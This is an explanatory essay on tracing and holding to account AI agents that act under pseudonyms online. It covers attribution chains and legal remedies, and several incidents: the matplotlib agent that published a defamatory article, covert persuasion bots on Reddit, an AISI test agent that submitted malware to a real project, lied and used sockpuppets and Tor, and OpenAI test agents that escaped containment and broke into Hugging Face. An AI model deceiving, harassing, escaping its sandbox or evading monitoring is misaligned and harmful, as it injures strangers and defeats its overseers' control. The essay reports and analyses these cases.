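# Accountability for AI agents that act under pseudonyms online

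## What holding an unnamed agent to account requires

An AI agent is a software system that uses an AI model to plan and carry out a task over many steps with little human direction. Agents now hold accounts on forums, code-sharing sites and messaging services, often under invented names. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that set it running and controls its instructions, tools and accounts. The account name need not identify the operator, so a stranger whom the agent harms may have no obvious way to find out who operates it. In February 2026, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library, described such an attack by "an AI agent of unknown ownership" in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

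Holding an unnamed agent to account means tracing its actions to someone who can answer for them, and then responding to what it did. Most of the vocabulary for discussing this comes from the older debate about people who use pseudonyms online.

### Names, and who can trace them

Anonymity is acting with no lasting name, so that nobody can tie an act to a person or to that person's other acts. Pseudonymity is acting under a lasting name that is not publicly tied to a legal person. People can reply to a pseudonym, and it can gain or lose a reputation. None of this settles whether someone could work out who is behind the name. In *Flood Control on the Information Ocean* (1996), the American law professor Michael Froomkin therefore separated how an author identifies herself from whether others can determine who she really is, which gives four cases.

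- **Traceable anonymity.** The message carries no name, but one intermediary knows the sender. Froomkin's example is an email relay that strips off the sender's address before forwarding the message, and whose owner may have kept a log. A newspaper letter printed "name and address supplied" works the same way.
- **Untraceable anonymity.** Someone leaves an unsigned leaflet, free of fingerprints, on a doorstep at night while nobody is looking.
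- **Traceable pseudonymity.** A subscriber picks an invented user name, and the internet provider knows whose account it is. Froomkin's own parents went online under a blend of their first names.
- **Untraceable pseudonymity.** Alice writes for years as "Andrea", sends everything through relays that keep no records, and adds a digital signature, a cryptographic mark that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Readers can be sure that one author wrote all of it, and nobody can tell them who.

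A pseudonym is traceable in practice only if the intermediary has kept the record and either will hand it over or can be compelled to by a court. If the relay's owner lives abroad, Froomkin notes, a judge may have to ask another country for help, which is slow and costly and often requires that the act be illegal in both countries. In a later, gloomier essay, *From Anonymity to Identification* (2015), Froomkin reserved the word "anonymity" for the untraceable kind and thought its prospects online were steadily worsening.

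An agent with a forum account and a rented AI model normally falls under traceable pseudonymity. It has a lasting name, and several companies hold records that could help identify who runs it, but no single company has enough of them to do so.

### From the post to a person

Tracing an agent means linking an act to an account, the account to its operator, and the operator to a legal person, meaning a human being or a company that a court can name.

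Suppose an agent calling itself Harbour Watch falsely claims on a town's community forum that an electrician took customers' deposits and never did the work. The electrician can see only the post, the name it was posted under and the time.

The forum has records of which account submitted the post, the email address used to open the account, and the IP address the post came from. These records usually make it easy to link the act to an account, unless somebody has hijacked the account.

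Tracing the account to its operator is harder. The IP address may belong to a hosting company that rents out servers, and only that company knows which customer rented this one. The model vendor, which hosts the model the agent calls, logs those calls against a customer account, and its logs probably contain the accusation as the model drafted it. But *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) points out that a vendor sees only what crosses its own interface, not what the agent then did with the text. The forum can see the post but cannot tell which vendor's model wrote it.

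The customer account at the vendor or hosting company may itself contain only a nickname and a throwaway email address. To link the account to a legal person, an investigator needs billing records and a bank or card issuer that checked someone's identity. A stolen card or a shell company can stop the investigation there.

Investigators of computer break-ins follow the same kind of trail. *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (Lin, 2016) traces a hypothetical attack from an IP address to an internet provider and then, by subpoena, to a subscriber. The provider may have kept the relevant log only briefly, or may share one address among many customers. In Lin's example, the subscriber is an 84-year-old woman whose computer an intruder had used to relay the attack. Lin compares the computer to a car that has killed a pedestrian, because the registration identifies the owner, who may not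 have been driving.

Lin separates three answers to the question of who did it: a machine, the person whose conduct set the act in motion (often whoever pressed the keys), and the party ultimately responsible. With an agent, there may have been nobody at the keys when the harm occurred, and evidence of what any human intended has to come from the instructions. Harbour Watch's operator might be a rival electrician who ordered a smear, or equally a resident who asked for a weekly digest of complaints about local tradespeople and whose agent confused two people with the same surname. The post would read the same in both cases, and the evidence to distinguish them is on the operator's machine and perhaps in the vendor's logs.

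Even a complete chain leaves legal questions open. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) list what a court must still settle about each act, including whether the person behind the agent had authority to do it, who is liable and for how much, and whether anyone can enforce the result. They argue that current technical protocols can show that an agent exists and that someone gave it access to a system, but not who is legally responsible for the agent. They are promoting their own registry scheme, but their point holds regardless of the scheme's merits.

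### What the injured party is after

The electrician could want several different things, most of which do not require the whole chain. Lin points out more generally that the kind of attribution worth seeking depends on what the seeker intends to do.

The mildest response is a warning, which requires a way to reach the operator but not the operator's name. The forum can message the account, or the vendor can pass a notice to its customer. The resident with the muddled digest would presumably take the post down on hearing of the mistake. A warning is useless against the rival electrician and may prompt him to delete evidence.

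Stopping the act requires control over something the agent depends on. The forum can remove the post and freeze the account. The hosting company can shut down the server, and a vendor that has found the right customer can slow, suspend or end that customer's access to the model. These steps also don't require knowing who the operator is. Chocron and colleagues describe a 2026 case in which an agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the company contained the attack before it knew whose agent it was. Freezing a forum account leaves the agent free to post elsewhere, while suspending the vendor account stops everything that agent does until the operator finds another vendor.

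A service can exclude an actor only if it can recognise that actor when it returns under a new account. The service doesn't need the actor's legal name, but it does need a lasting identifier that is hard to replace. Unlinkability, which means that no one can tell that two acts came from the same party, makes exclusion impossible.

Only redress, meaning someone to sue or prosecute, needs every link, and even those are not sufficient. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) note in *How to Count AIs* that the human behind an agent may be abroad, dead, impossible to find or "judgment-proof", meaning without assets worth pursuing.

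David Clark and Susan Landau, writing about hacking, thought the occasions when it helps to identify an individual person were "very limited". They were mainly concerned with intruders in other countries who steal data from American companies and agencies. In those cases, a name may not lead to anyone an American court can reach. A name is much more useful to an electrician defamed by someone who lives in the same town.

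### How an agent differs from a person with a pseudonym

Holding an unnamed agent to account is in many respects like holding an unnamed person to account. Agents "are not inherently more anonymous than humans", Chocron and colleagues write, because they use the same accounts and networks and leave the same kinds of traces. As with human attackers, the evidence is scattered across companies. Investigators can already follow such a trail in a single case, but large numbers of cases are hard to handle because each incident requires its own requests to several organisations. An agent that runs on a vendor's model also leaves a record that a person typing a post would not, the vendor's log of the model's inputs and outputs. If the operator runs the model on their own hardware, nobody else holds such a log.

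The clearest difference between agents and people is how easily they can start again under a new identity. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, say that agents lack "identity friction". A person cannot easily shed a face, fingerprints and a circle of acquaintances, whereas an agent under sanction can potentially copy itself and obtain fresh credentials, much as a firm may dissolve to escape its debts and reopen under a new name. Arbel and colleagues call starting a new copy "millions of times easier" than stealing a human identity. The figure is rhetorical rather than measured, but it is hard to dispute that copying is easier. A new copy still needs a new account, though, and a forum that demands a phone number demands it of agents and people alike, so how easily an agent can return depends on the service. Easily obtained accounts weaken exclusion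 more than other sanctions, and they also make Sybil attacks easier, in which one actor poses as many.

An agent also has no body to imprison and, under present law, no property to lose. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) adds that it lacks the legal personhood and intent that criminal responsibility traditionally requires. Courts have so far attributed what the software does to the people behind it. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case, the airline argued in effect that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own statements. The tribunal called the argument remarkable and held the airline responsible. In August 2026 the technology-law site Techdirt reported that a US federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, had ruled that under the federal hacking law a person, not the agentic tool, does the "accessing". Determining which person is responsible is harder,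 though it was easy in *Moffatt* because everyone knew whose chatbot it was.

Punishment reaches only humans and their companies, and the operator may not have known of the act. Chocron and colleagues describe an agent that is assigned to reduce cancellations, discovers that guilt-laden messages work, and escalates to harassment. Another agent reads a malicious instruction planted on a web page and begins leaking data. Penalising operators afterwards may lead them to choose and supervise agents more carefully, but Blycha and colleagues see no demonstrated effect on what the agent does next. Arbel and colleagues observe that anyone who runs an agent risks liability for its mistakes, so even a well-meaning operator has some reason to prefer that the agent's acts be hard to trace.

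The Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025) summarises a workshop where some participants doubted that negligence law, with its tests of foreseeability and the "reasonable person", could handle such cases. The group saw value in assigning responsibility in advance, for instance through strict liability, under which a party pays whether or not it was at fault. That would spare the electrician from proving what Harbour Watch's operator knew, but it would not help the electrician find the operator.

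There may also be no operator left to find. Leibo and colleagues imagine an agent that earns enough to pay its own server bills and outlives its owner. They would treat it as maritime law treats a ship, which a court can seize and sell when the owner is out of reach. P.A. Lopez, founder of the AI Rights Institute, raises the same gap in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* (2026). Arbel and colleagues argue that agents pursue goals and respond to costs, so the law could deter them directly by letting them run companies with property at stake. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* rejects the analogy with punishing humans. Even if such deterrence works, letting agents run companies does little for someone facing an agent with no visible owner. The law would require the companies to have identifiable human owners, and an operator who wants to stay hidden has no reason to register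 one.

### Two claims on the same records

Froomkin thinks the strongest moral objection to anonymity is that it damages society's ability to redress legitimate claims. He asks people who say that nobody believes an unsigned attack to imagine finding posters on the neighbourhood lampposts accusing them of paedophilia. An online libel spreads further than a poster, and copies may survive indefinitely. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting in a 1995 US Supreme Court case on unsigned election leaflets, wrote that anonymity "facilitates wrong by eliminating accountability".

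People who rely on anonymity have as much at stake. An employee who reports wrongdoing may lose a job, and a critic of a violent sect or a repressive government may lose far more. A woman who has fled an abusive partner may need to ask for help without revealing where she lives. Froomkin mentions questions about sexually transmitted diseases, which many people would never ask under their own names on a permanently archived forum. In 1958 the Supreme Court refused to let Alabama compel the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, to disclose its members' names, because exposure would have put them in danger.

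Any of these people might now use an agent to write or post for them, so a rule about agents would apply to them too. According to *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), companies that sell identity systems for agents already treat "no anonymous agents" as a baseline and tie each agent to a verified person or organisation. Such a rule would have helped the electrician. But suppose the accusation had been true, and Harbour Watch's operator had been a former apprentice afraid of never working in the town again. The forum, the hosting company, the vendor and the bank would hold the same records, and the electrician would make the same request for them, insisting that the post was a lie.

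## The matplotlib incident, an agent with no visible owner

The best-documented case of an agent harming a stranger who could not find its operator began on 10 February 2026, when a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib. GitHub is a site where programmers share code. Outsiders can propose changes to a project, known as pull requests, which its maintainers accept or close.

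The account, "MJ Rathbun", ran on OpenClaw, a free program released only weeks earlier. An OpenClaw agent runs on its owner's computer or a rented server and uses whatever AI model the owner connects. Its personality comes from a plain-text file called SOUL.md, which both the owner and the agent can edit. Many of these agents also posted on Moltbook, a forum meant only for agents. *Lessons from Moltbook* (Tran, 2026) reports that the forum had more than 1.5 million registered accounts about two weeks after its launch. Joining required only an unverified X account, according to *OpenClaw Matplotlib Incident (2026)* (Longterm Wiki, 2026), a machine-written summary that is weaker evidence than the first-hand posts.

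### From a code change to an apology

The change replaced one function with a faster equivalent. *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026), a post on the agent's own blog, describes a first attempt that replaced all 52 uses of the function across 20 files and failed matplotlib's automatic checks almost at once. The agent then limited the change to three places it judged safe. *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026) reports a 36% speedup.

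Scott Shambaugh, the volunteer maintainer, closed the request. Matplotlib requires a human who can show that they understand any new code, and the maintainers had set this task aside for beginners. Shambaugh had found the speedup himself and had spent longer writing it up than the change itself would have taken him, according to The Shamblog's second post. The maintainers later decided that the gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines, so they would not have merged the code anyway.

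The agent published an article of about 1,100 words, titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", within about 40 minutes of the closure, according to Longterm Wiki's timeline. The article used Shambaugh's record of contributions to call him a hypocrite and attributed his decision to insecurity and fear of competition. Shambaugh says it also presented invented details as fact. The agent linked to the article from the pull request, where other maintainers objected. On Wednesday 11 February, it posted an apology acknowledging that it had broken the project's code of conduct. The Register's *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request* (2026) could not establish whether the agent or a human had written the apology.

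Shambaugh published the first of his four posts the next day. By his rough count, about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked directly to its blog. Then the technology site Ars Technica ran a story on the affair that attributed to him quotations an AI tool had made up. The site retracted the story, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. In his third post, Shambaugh treats this as an example of accountability working, because readers knew whom to blame and could put pressure on the publication. At that point, nobody had come forward to answer for the agent, MJ Rathbun.

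### What outsiders could establish

Shambaugh used public GitHub data to chart what crabby-rathbun had done and when, following a method sent to him by a reader, Robert Lehmann. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and published the attack eight hours into that stretch. This is good evidence that software was doing most of the work. Shambaugh also looked for clues to the operator in the times of day, but the agent was often replying to other people, so he thought the pattern mostly reflected when American users were awake.

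The account was ten days old when it submitted the change. Its profile had a row of crustacean emoji, which Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) identified as a sign of OpenClaw. When someone asked whether it was human, it said it was an AI assistant run through OpenClaw. A law requiring bots to disclose that they are bots would therefore have given Shambaugh no new information.

The evidence pointing to a person was weaker. Longterm Wiki lists two email addresses from the revision history of the agent's website, one at Gmail and one at crabbyrathbun.dev. The domain's registrar may have the owner's billing details, but registrars often hide owners' names from the public. The earliest setup work, which probably needed a human, happened mostly between 18:00 and 19:00 UTC. That is mid-morning in California and early evening in Paris, so it hardly narrows the search.

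In his third post, Shambaugh invited the operator to contact him anonymously and described a way to prove ownership. The claimant would send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts, which would show control of the account without revealing a name. Someone came forward in mid-February and demonstrated control by uploading a statement to the agent's blog, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*.

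The operator never gave a legal name. According to The Shamblog's fourth post, the operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which kept the operator's personal data away from it. The operator also switched between models from several vendors so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. Shambaugh found a few clues to the operator's location and demographic but withheld them to avoid a witch hunt. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* lists the deployer and the underlying model as unknown.

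The operator then shut the agent down and deleted its virtual machine and server. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* quotes a notice on the GitHub profile that described the agent's internal structure as "unrecoverable". The deleted machine was the most likely place to find the operator's messages to the agent and earlier versions of SOUL.md.

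### How far a human directed the agent

The operator claimed to have given very little direction. The agent's standing task was to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and submit the fixes. It was also told to blog often, so that the operator could read the blog instead of fielding messages. When the agent reported a comment on one of its requests, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

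The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. Shambaugh's copy of the statement includes the words "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the denials before and after them suggest that a "not" is missing. The operator says the only instruction after maintainers complained was to "act more professional".

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the article without anyone instructing it or approving the text, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human posed as an AI. These are one well-informed person's estimates, and the evidence behind them is uneven.

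The evidence is strongest against the possibility that a human was posing as the agent. The agent researched and published consecutive posts of about a thousand words faster than a person could have by hand. The posts have the marks of AI prose, while the operator's statement has spelling mistakes and a wandering style. The operator's text also uses curly apostrophes, while the agent's uses straight ones. In favor of a human impostor, Shambaugh notes that nobody had recorded an attack of this type before, and that an early study from Tsinghua University attributed 54% of Moltbook activity to humans masquerading as bots.

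This evidence does little to show whether the agent acted alone or had just received a five-word order to hit back. In either case, it would have produced the same kind of article at the same speed, in the middle of the same 59 hours. Shambaugh has to rely on less direct evidence to tell which happened.

Some evidence favours the operator's account. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd for a troll, and it wrote on GitHub that it had received corrective guidance only after the incident. SOUL.md could also explain the agent's behaviour without an order from the operator. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it to have strong opinions, support free speech and not "stand down" when it was right. The operator published a copy of the file, and the agent had posted one before the shutdown. The two match, except that the agent's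 copy lacks the last few lines, but the match adds little support because the operator controlled both channels.

Other facts suggest that the operator may have directed the attack. The operator could message the agent at any point in those 59 hours, left it running for six days after the attack, and may have invented the whole statement. Within hours of the story spreading, somebody launched a cryptocurrency token in the agent's name. This would suggest a motive if the operator launched it, but Shambaugh thinks opportunists were more likely responsible. One commenter on his blog thought the attack was so unlike the agent's other posts that they suspected a human was posing as the agent.

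Daniel Feenberg, a reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *Malicious AI* (2026), objected that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing the prompt. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* likewise concluded that the public information could not settle the matter. Both judgements hold up fairly well. The operator later released SOUL.md, but that file contains standing instructions and does not show what the operator typed on the night of the attack. Those messages may be spread across the logs of several model vendors.

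Even if the agent did act alone, it is unclear who made it so combative. "Your a scientific programming God!" looks like a person typed it, but other lines resemble AI prose, and OpenClaw's default file includes an invitation for the agent to rewrite it. The operator did not know when the lines about standing down and free speech were added or changed, and mentioned that the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on. Shambaugh suspects that the operator planted several lines and the agent added others.

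He also thinks the answer matters less than people assume, since harassment of this kind is now easy to carry out and hard to trace whichever version is true. He is right about the danger to the next target, but less so about redress, because a court would want to know what the operator did.

### What Shambaugh could have done

GitHub's terms make the holder of a "machine account" responsible for what it does, and a spokesperson told The Register that users may set one up with a valid email address on that condition. Shambaugh could report such an account with only its name and the offending post, but the rule provided no way to reach its holder. GitHub did not specify whether the holder must have a working public address, reply to inquiries or take part in any grievance process beyond the site's ordinary abuse reports. The Register wrote to the agent's Gmail address and had received no reply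 when it published.

GitHub could also have suspended the account. It hosted the agent's blog too, so it could have taken down the article and stopped the code submissions together. Shambaugh would have had to persuade GitHub that the article broke its rules, but he would not have had to show who ran the agent or whether a human had ordered the attack. He asked GitHub *not* to delete the account, because he wanted a public record of the event, and asked the operator to shut the agent down instead. Matplotlib could also have banned the agent. Shambaugh wrote in his reply on the pull request that personal attacks like these would normally bring an immediate ban, but that he was holding off to see how the situation developed.

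It is unclear what happened to the article. The Register reported that someone had removed it, without knowing who, and that a copy was still accessible in the site's revision history. In his fourth post, Shambaugh writes that the article stayed up after the apology, which he counts as a sign that no operator was watching. Longterm Wiki says that someone removed or renamed it, which might explain the disagreement.

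A suspension would not have stopped the operator from opening another GitHub account. According to Longterm Wiki, the agent had suggested resubmitting the change from a different account. The Shamblog's first post points out that no AI company could switch off OpenClaw agents, because the software was already on hundreds of thousands of personal computers. Even a willing owner can struggle to stop one. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that Meta's director of AI safety could not stop her OpenClaw agent from her phone while it was deleting her inbox, and had to run to the computer it was on.

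A defamation suit would have required far more. In the United States, a plaintiff can sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the court to order companies such as GitHub to hand over account records, though courts differ on the test for granting such an order. Shambaugh would also have needed to identify false statements of fact that damaged his reputation. Much of the article speculates about his motives, and a court might well treat "insecurity, plain and simple" as opinion. The invented details would better support a claim. Suing GitHub over the article would probably have failed, because federal law generally shields websites from liability for what their users post.

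Shambaugh would also have had to prove fault, which is where the dispute over the agent's autonomy matters. If the operator ordered the attack, the case resembles one against any other anonymous author. If the operator never read it, Shambaugh would have had to argue that it was negligent to give an agent those instructions and a blog and then leave it unsupervised. If the court had treated him as a public figure in this controversy, he would have had to show instead that the operator knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded the truth, which is difficult if the operator had not seen them. The best evidence on either point was on the machine that the operator deleted.

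A court order to GitHub might have revealed only a Gmail address and a rented server's IP address. Even if it had revealed a name, Shambaugh would have had to show how much the article had harmed him, though by his account his quick rebuttal had worked for the time being. He mentions no lawsuit in his four posts.

### Whether the case is typical

No comparably documented case of harassment by an agent with an unknown operator seems to have occurred in the next nine months. In November 2026, the researcher J. Nathan Matias asked on Mastodon whether anyone was collecting examples. Matias (2026) expected both deliberate and unintended harassment by agents to become more common, and gave Shambaugh's case as an example. A commenter on The Shamblog described closing a social media page after a stalker targeted it with 300 bots. That account is unverified, and the commenter believed they knew who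 was responsible.

Known cases may be scarce partly because they are hard to recognise. Controlled experiments cannot make up for this shortage. *Agents of Chaos* gave agents email accounts, persistent storage and virtual machines, much as Rathbun's operator did, but each agent had a designated owner. The study also notes how little evidence exists on which failures emerge in practice.

The operator's setup was probably ordinary for OpenClaw, apart from switching between vendors. Shambaugh was unusually well placed to respond. The agent said openly that it was an AI, and it worked on a site that publishes detailed activity records. Shambaugh already understood how such agents worked, had removed his personal information from data brokers, and could spend hours that day drafting a reply. He still learned about the operator only because the operator decided to write to him.

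## Three incidents in which attribution came from the operator's side

In three larger incidents, as with MJ Rathbun, the people affected learned from the operator's side who was behind the accounts. The operators were a university research team, a government laboratory and an AI company. Two of them did not know at first what their own agents were doing.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with nearly four million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Someone who changes their mind awards the successful reply a "delta". The forum forbids undisclosed AI-generated comments. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich broke that rule to measure how well language models persuade people who do not know they are talking to one.

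Ho (2025) reported in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* that the team had tried to launch 34 accounts. Within two weeks, 21 had received shadow bans, which hide an account's posts from everyone else. The other 13 stayed active. The moderators said the experiment produced about 1,700 comments in total.

The system had less freedom than most agents. Language models drafted 16 candidate replies to each post, another model picked the best, and a researcher checked it for harm. For some posts, a model also guessed the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history. A good deal of invented biography passed the researcher's check. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one account that claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, another that criticised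 Black Lives Matter "as a Black man", and a third that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter.

The draft *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) reports comments on 1,061 posts, of which 478 remained after the researchers excluded those later missing from the site. Replies tailored to the poster's guessed traits earned a delta 18% of the time and untailored replies 17%, so the profiling made no detectable difference. Replies from a model trained on comments that had previously won deltas earned one 9% of the time. The human baseline was 3%. That figure includes many casual replies, but the tailored comments also did better than 99% of individual users who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year. The comparison still slightly favors the models, because the team dropped more than half of its posts and the draft does not separate the effect of the arguments from that of the made-up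 life stories.

According to the draft, no user ever raised the concern that AI might have written the comments. Most of the 34 accounts had been flagged on Reddit, but the flags did not lead the company to the experiment. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said the company learned of it only afterwards, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

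The moderators learned of the experiment when the researchers wrote to them, as planned, after the commenting had ended. The moderators told the forum on 26 April 2025, but the researchers remained unnamed. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the researchers asked the moderators for anonymity, and they answered questions from a shared Reddit account that the moderators had vetted.

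The university knew who the anonymous researchers were, so it was able to act. After the moderators filed an ethics complaint, the university told them, by their account, that it had formally warned the principal investigator. It declined to block publication, calling the risks minimal and the findings important. Lee then announced that Reddit was preparing formal legal demands, and two days later Ho reported that the researchers had decided not to publish. By then the accounts linked to the experiment had been suspended. The university's ethics committee had advised beforehand that the study should inform participants as far as possible and fully follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The committee said it would review such studies more strictly in future and coordinate with the communities involved.

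The moderators would have refused permission if asked. The researchers defended not warning users by arguing that people behave differently when they know someone is trying to persuade them, and that a malicious actor would not warn them either. But a malicious actor would not have sent the disclosure message, and without it users would probably have kept taking the 13 accounts for unusually persuasive strangers.

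### The AI Security Institute's runaway test

The Zurich researchers had read what they posted, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, took up to three days to notice that one of its agents was trying to deceive people on GitHub.

AISI measures how well models can carry out cyberattacks by running agents on simulated networks, where they have to find, for example, a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it ran 122 such tests with seven models. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in 10 of the runs acted outside the simulation, taking 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 acted outside the simulation in about one in five of its 43 runs, although AISI attributes most of the trouble to a sustained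 effort by one agent.

That agent had mistaken a real open-source project, myNetwork, for a way into the simulated network. It opened a GitHub account and proposed a change containing malware. Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, found the proposal and posted a warning. The agent, which nobody had instructed to deceive anyone, denied the charge, edited the change to look harmless, and used a second account to vouch for the first in the discussion. It also emailed developers under invented names.

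According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), Demir briefly doubted his own judgement, but then ran the code in an isolated environment and confirmed that it was malicious. The project's maintainer refused the change. Demir told Reuters that he had thought his opponent was human "because it was clearly lying to me" (Carrier Management, 2026). He learned that it was an AI agent when AISI contacted him.

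The activity would have been hard to trace from GitHub, where it looked like two people agreeing with each other. The agent had also sent traffic through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. Agents in separate runs found and reused one another's accounts, so an account did not reliably correspond to one agent. SC Media reports that GitHub suspended one of the accounts over malicious repositories and that the agent appealed. The campaign continued after the suspension.

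Tor hid the agent from GitHub, but AISI, the agent's operator, could see data leaving its own test machine through Tor. Its security monitoring flagged this traffic on the morning of 28 July. Staff began reading the agent's record within minutes and found the malicious proposal. They had stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Over the following days, they reviewed all 122 runs, which contained more than 212,000 messages according to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers in UK government hacking*. AISI then told GitHub, helped to remove what the agents had left behind, and contacted the people they had targeted. It published its findings on 4 August.

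The alarm was partly luck, because it came from general network security monitoring. AISI was not monitoring the test itself as it ran. If the agent had used an ordinary connection, the alarm might have come much later. Demir and the maintainer had stopped the attack without AISI's help and without knowing who was behind it.

AISI asks readers to interpret the episode with caution. It had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, a combination unavailable to the public. In some runs, it had also supplied the wrong instructions, which made the task look impossible without going out of bounds. The agents had no instruction to leave real people alone. Given these conditions, Willison (2026) called attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising". Schneier, in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*,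 read the prompt AISI had published and concluded that the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking them.

These objections explain well why the agent attacked something, but less well why it invented a witness. AISI says that some agents went out of bounds even when they had the correct instructions and could have solved the task as intended. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety company Apollo Research, told Scientific American in *AI agents went rogue again* that similar behaviour in models from several developers suggests a stubborn problem. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute gave the magazine a less dramatic explanation: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks".

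AISI does not know how far the agent understood that its targets were real. In its reasoning, the agent sometimes treated the setting as the real world and sometimes as part of the test. AISI also had only a summary of that reasoning, written by a smaller Anthropic model. The Record reports that the summarising model at one point appeared to refuse to continue, with a message about not assisting with social engineering. AISI took this as support for the view that the agent's reasoning was deceptive. The refusal may support that view, but it does not show whether the agent thought its targets were real, because an agent can also plan a deception within what it takes to be a game.

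### Two investigations of one break-in

The victim and the operator each investigated half of the Hugging Face break-in. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face's first public account, stated on 16 July that an intruder had broken into part of the company's systems over a weekend and taken credentials and a limited amount of internal data. Staff used an AI model to work through more than 17,000 recorded events and concluded that an autonomous agent system had run the entire attack. They closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and reported the break-in to law enforcement.

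The company had reconstructed the agents' actions in great detail, but it did not know whose agents they were, which model had powered them, or whether any vendor held logs of their activity.

OpenAI had the logs. It had been testing how well an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol could exploit software flaws. The agents had escaped their closed test environment and gone to Hugging Face to look for the answers. OpenAI did not know this when it read the disclosure. According to its later technical report, OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data.

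Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring picked up unusual activity inside its research systems, which staff traced to the same kind of test. Nothing yet connected the activity to Hugging Face. On 20 July, the staff searched files that the agents had stored in an account at another company, found Hugging Face credentials, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because its intruder had taken them. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account.

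OpenAI (2026) publicly took responsibility the next day. The match depended on details that each company could recognise only after the other had described them. Some researchers now want to make such comparisons routine through a shared protocol. The server name might eventually have led Hugging Face to OpenAI anyway, but on 16 July, three days after the intrusion ended, Hugging Face was still writing that it did not know which model it had faced.

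OpenAI had earlier chances to notice. On 27 June, an alert led staff to agents that were probing the internal network and messaging one another during the same evaluation. The on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked an internal server offline. Staff found signs of a serious compromise, made repairs, and resumed this type of testing on 7 July, one day before the agents again reached the internet. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The company was unaware of the attack on Hugging Face, but some of its staff knew well before then that these agents were accessing systems they should not.

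Most of this account comes from OpenAI. The evaluation group METR (2026) took part in an independent review of how the models behaved, but the review did not cover OpenAI's investigation process. OpenAI and Hugging Face are also on good terms, so neither had much reason to challenge the other's version in public. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration, and OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to a restricted programme for security work. The outline is still probably accurate, because it does not make OpenAI look good to have asked its victim for help without realising that it had caused the damage.

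Delangue said he saw no malicious intent. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement.

### When the operator does not know

For about a week in the Hugging Face incident, the operator did not know what its agents had done, and the victim did not know who the operator was. The operator therefore could not take responsibility, and the victim could not notify it. On its side, the operator could find out only through its own monitoring, together with records good enough to show which agent had done what.

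Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the summer's incidents had different causes. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, AISI deliberately allowed internet access, and Anthropic and Meta had each accidentally connected agents to the internet in their own tests. "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored," he said. This fairly describes AISI's test, but it understates OpenAI's responsibility, because OpenAI's monitoring had worked on 27 June and people decided to carry on.

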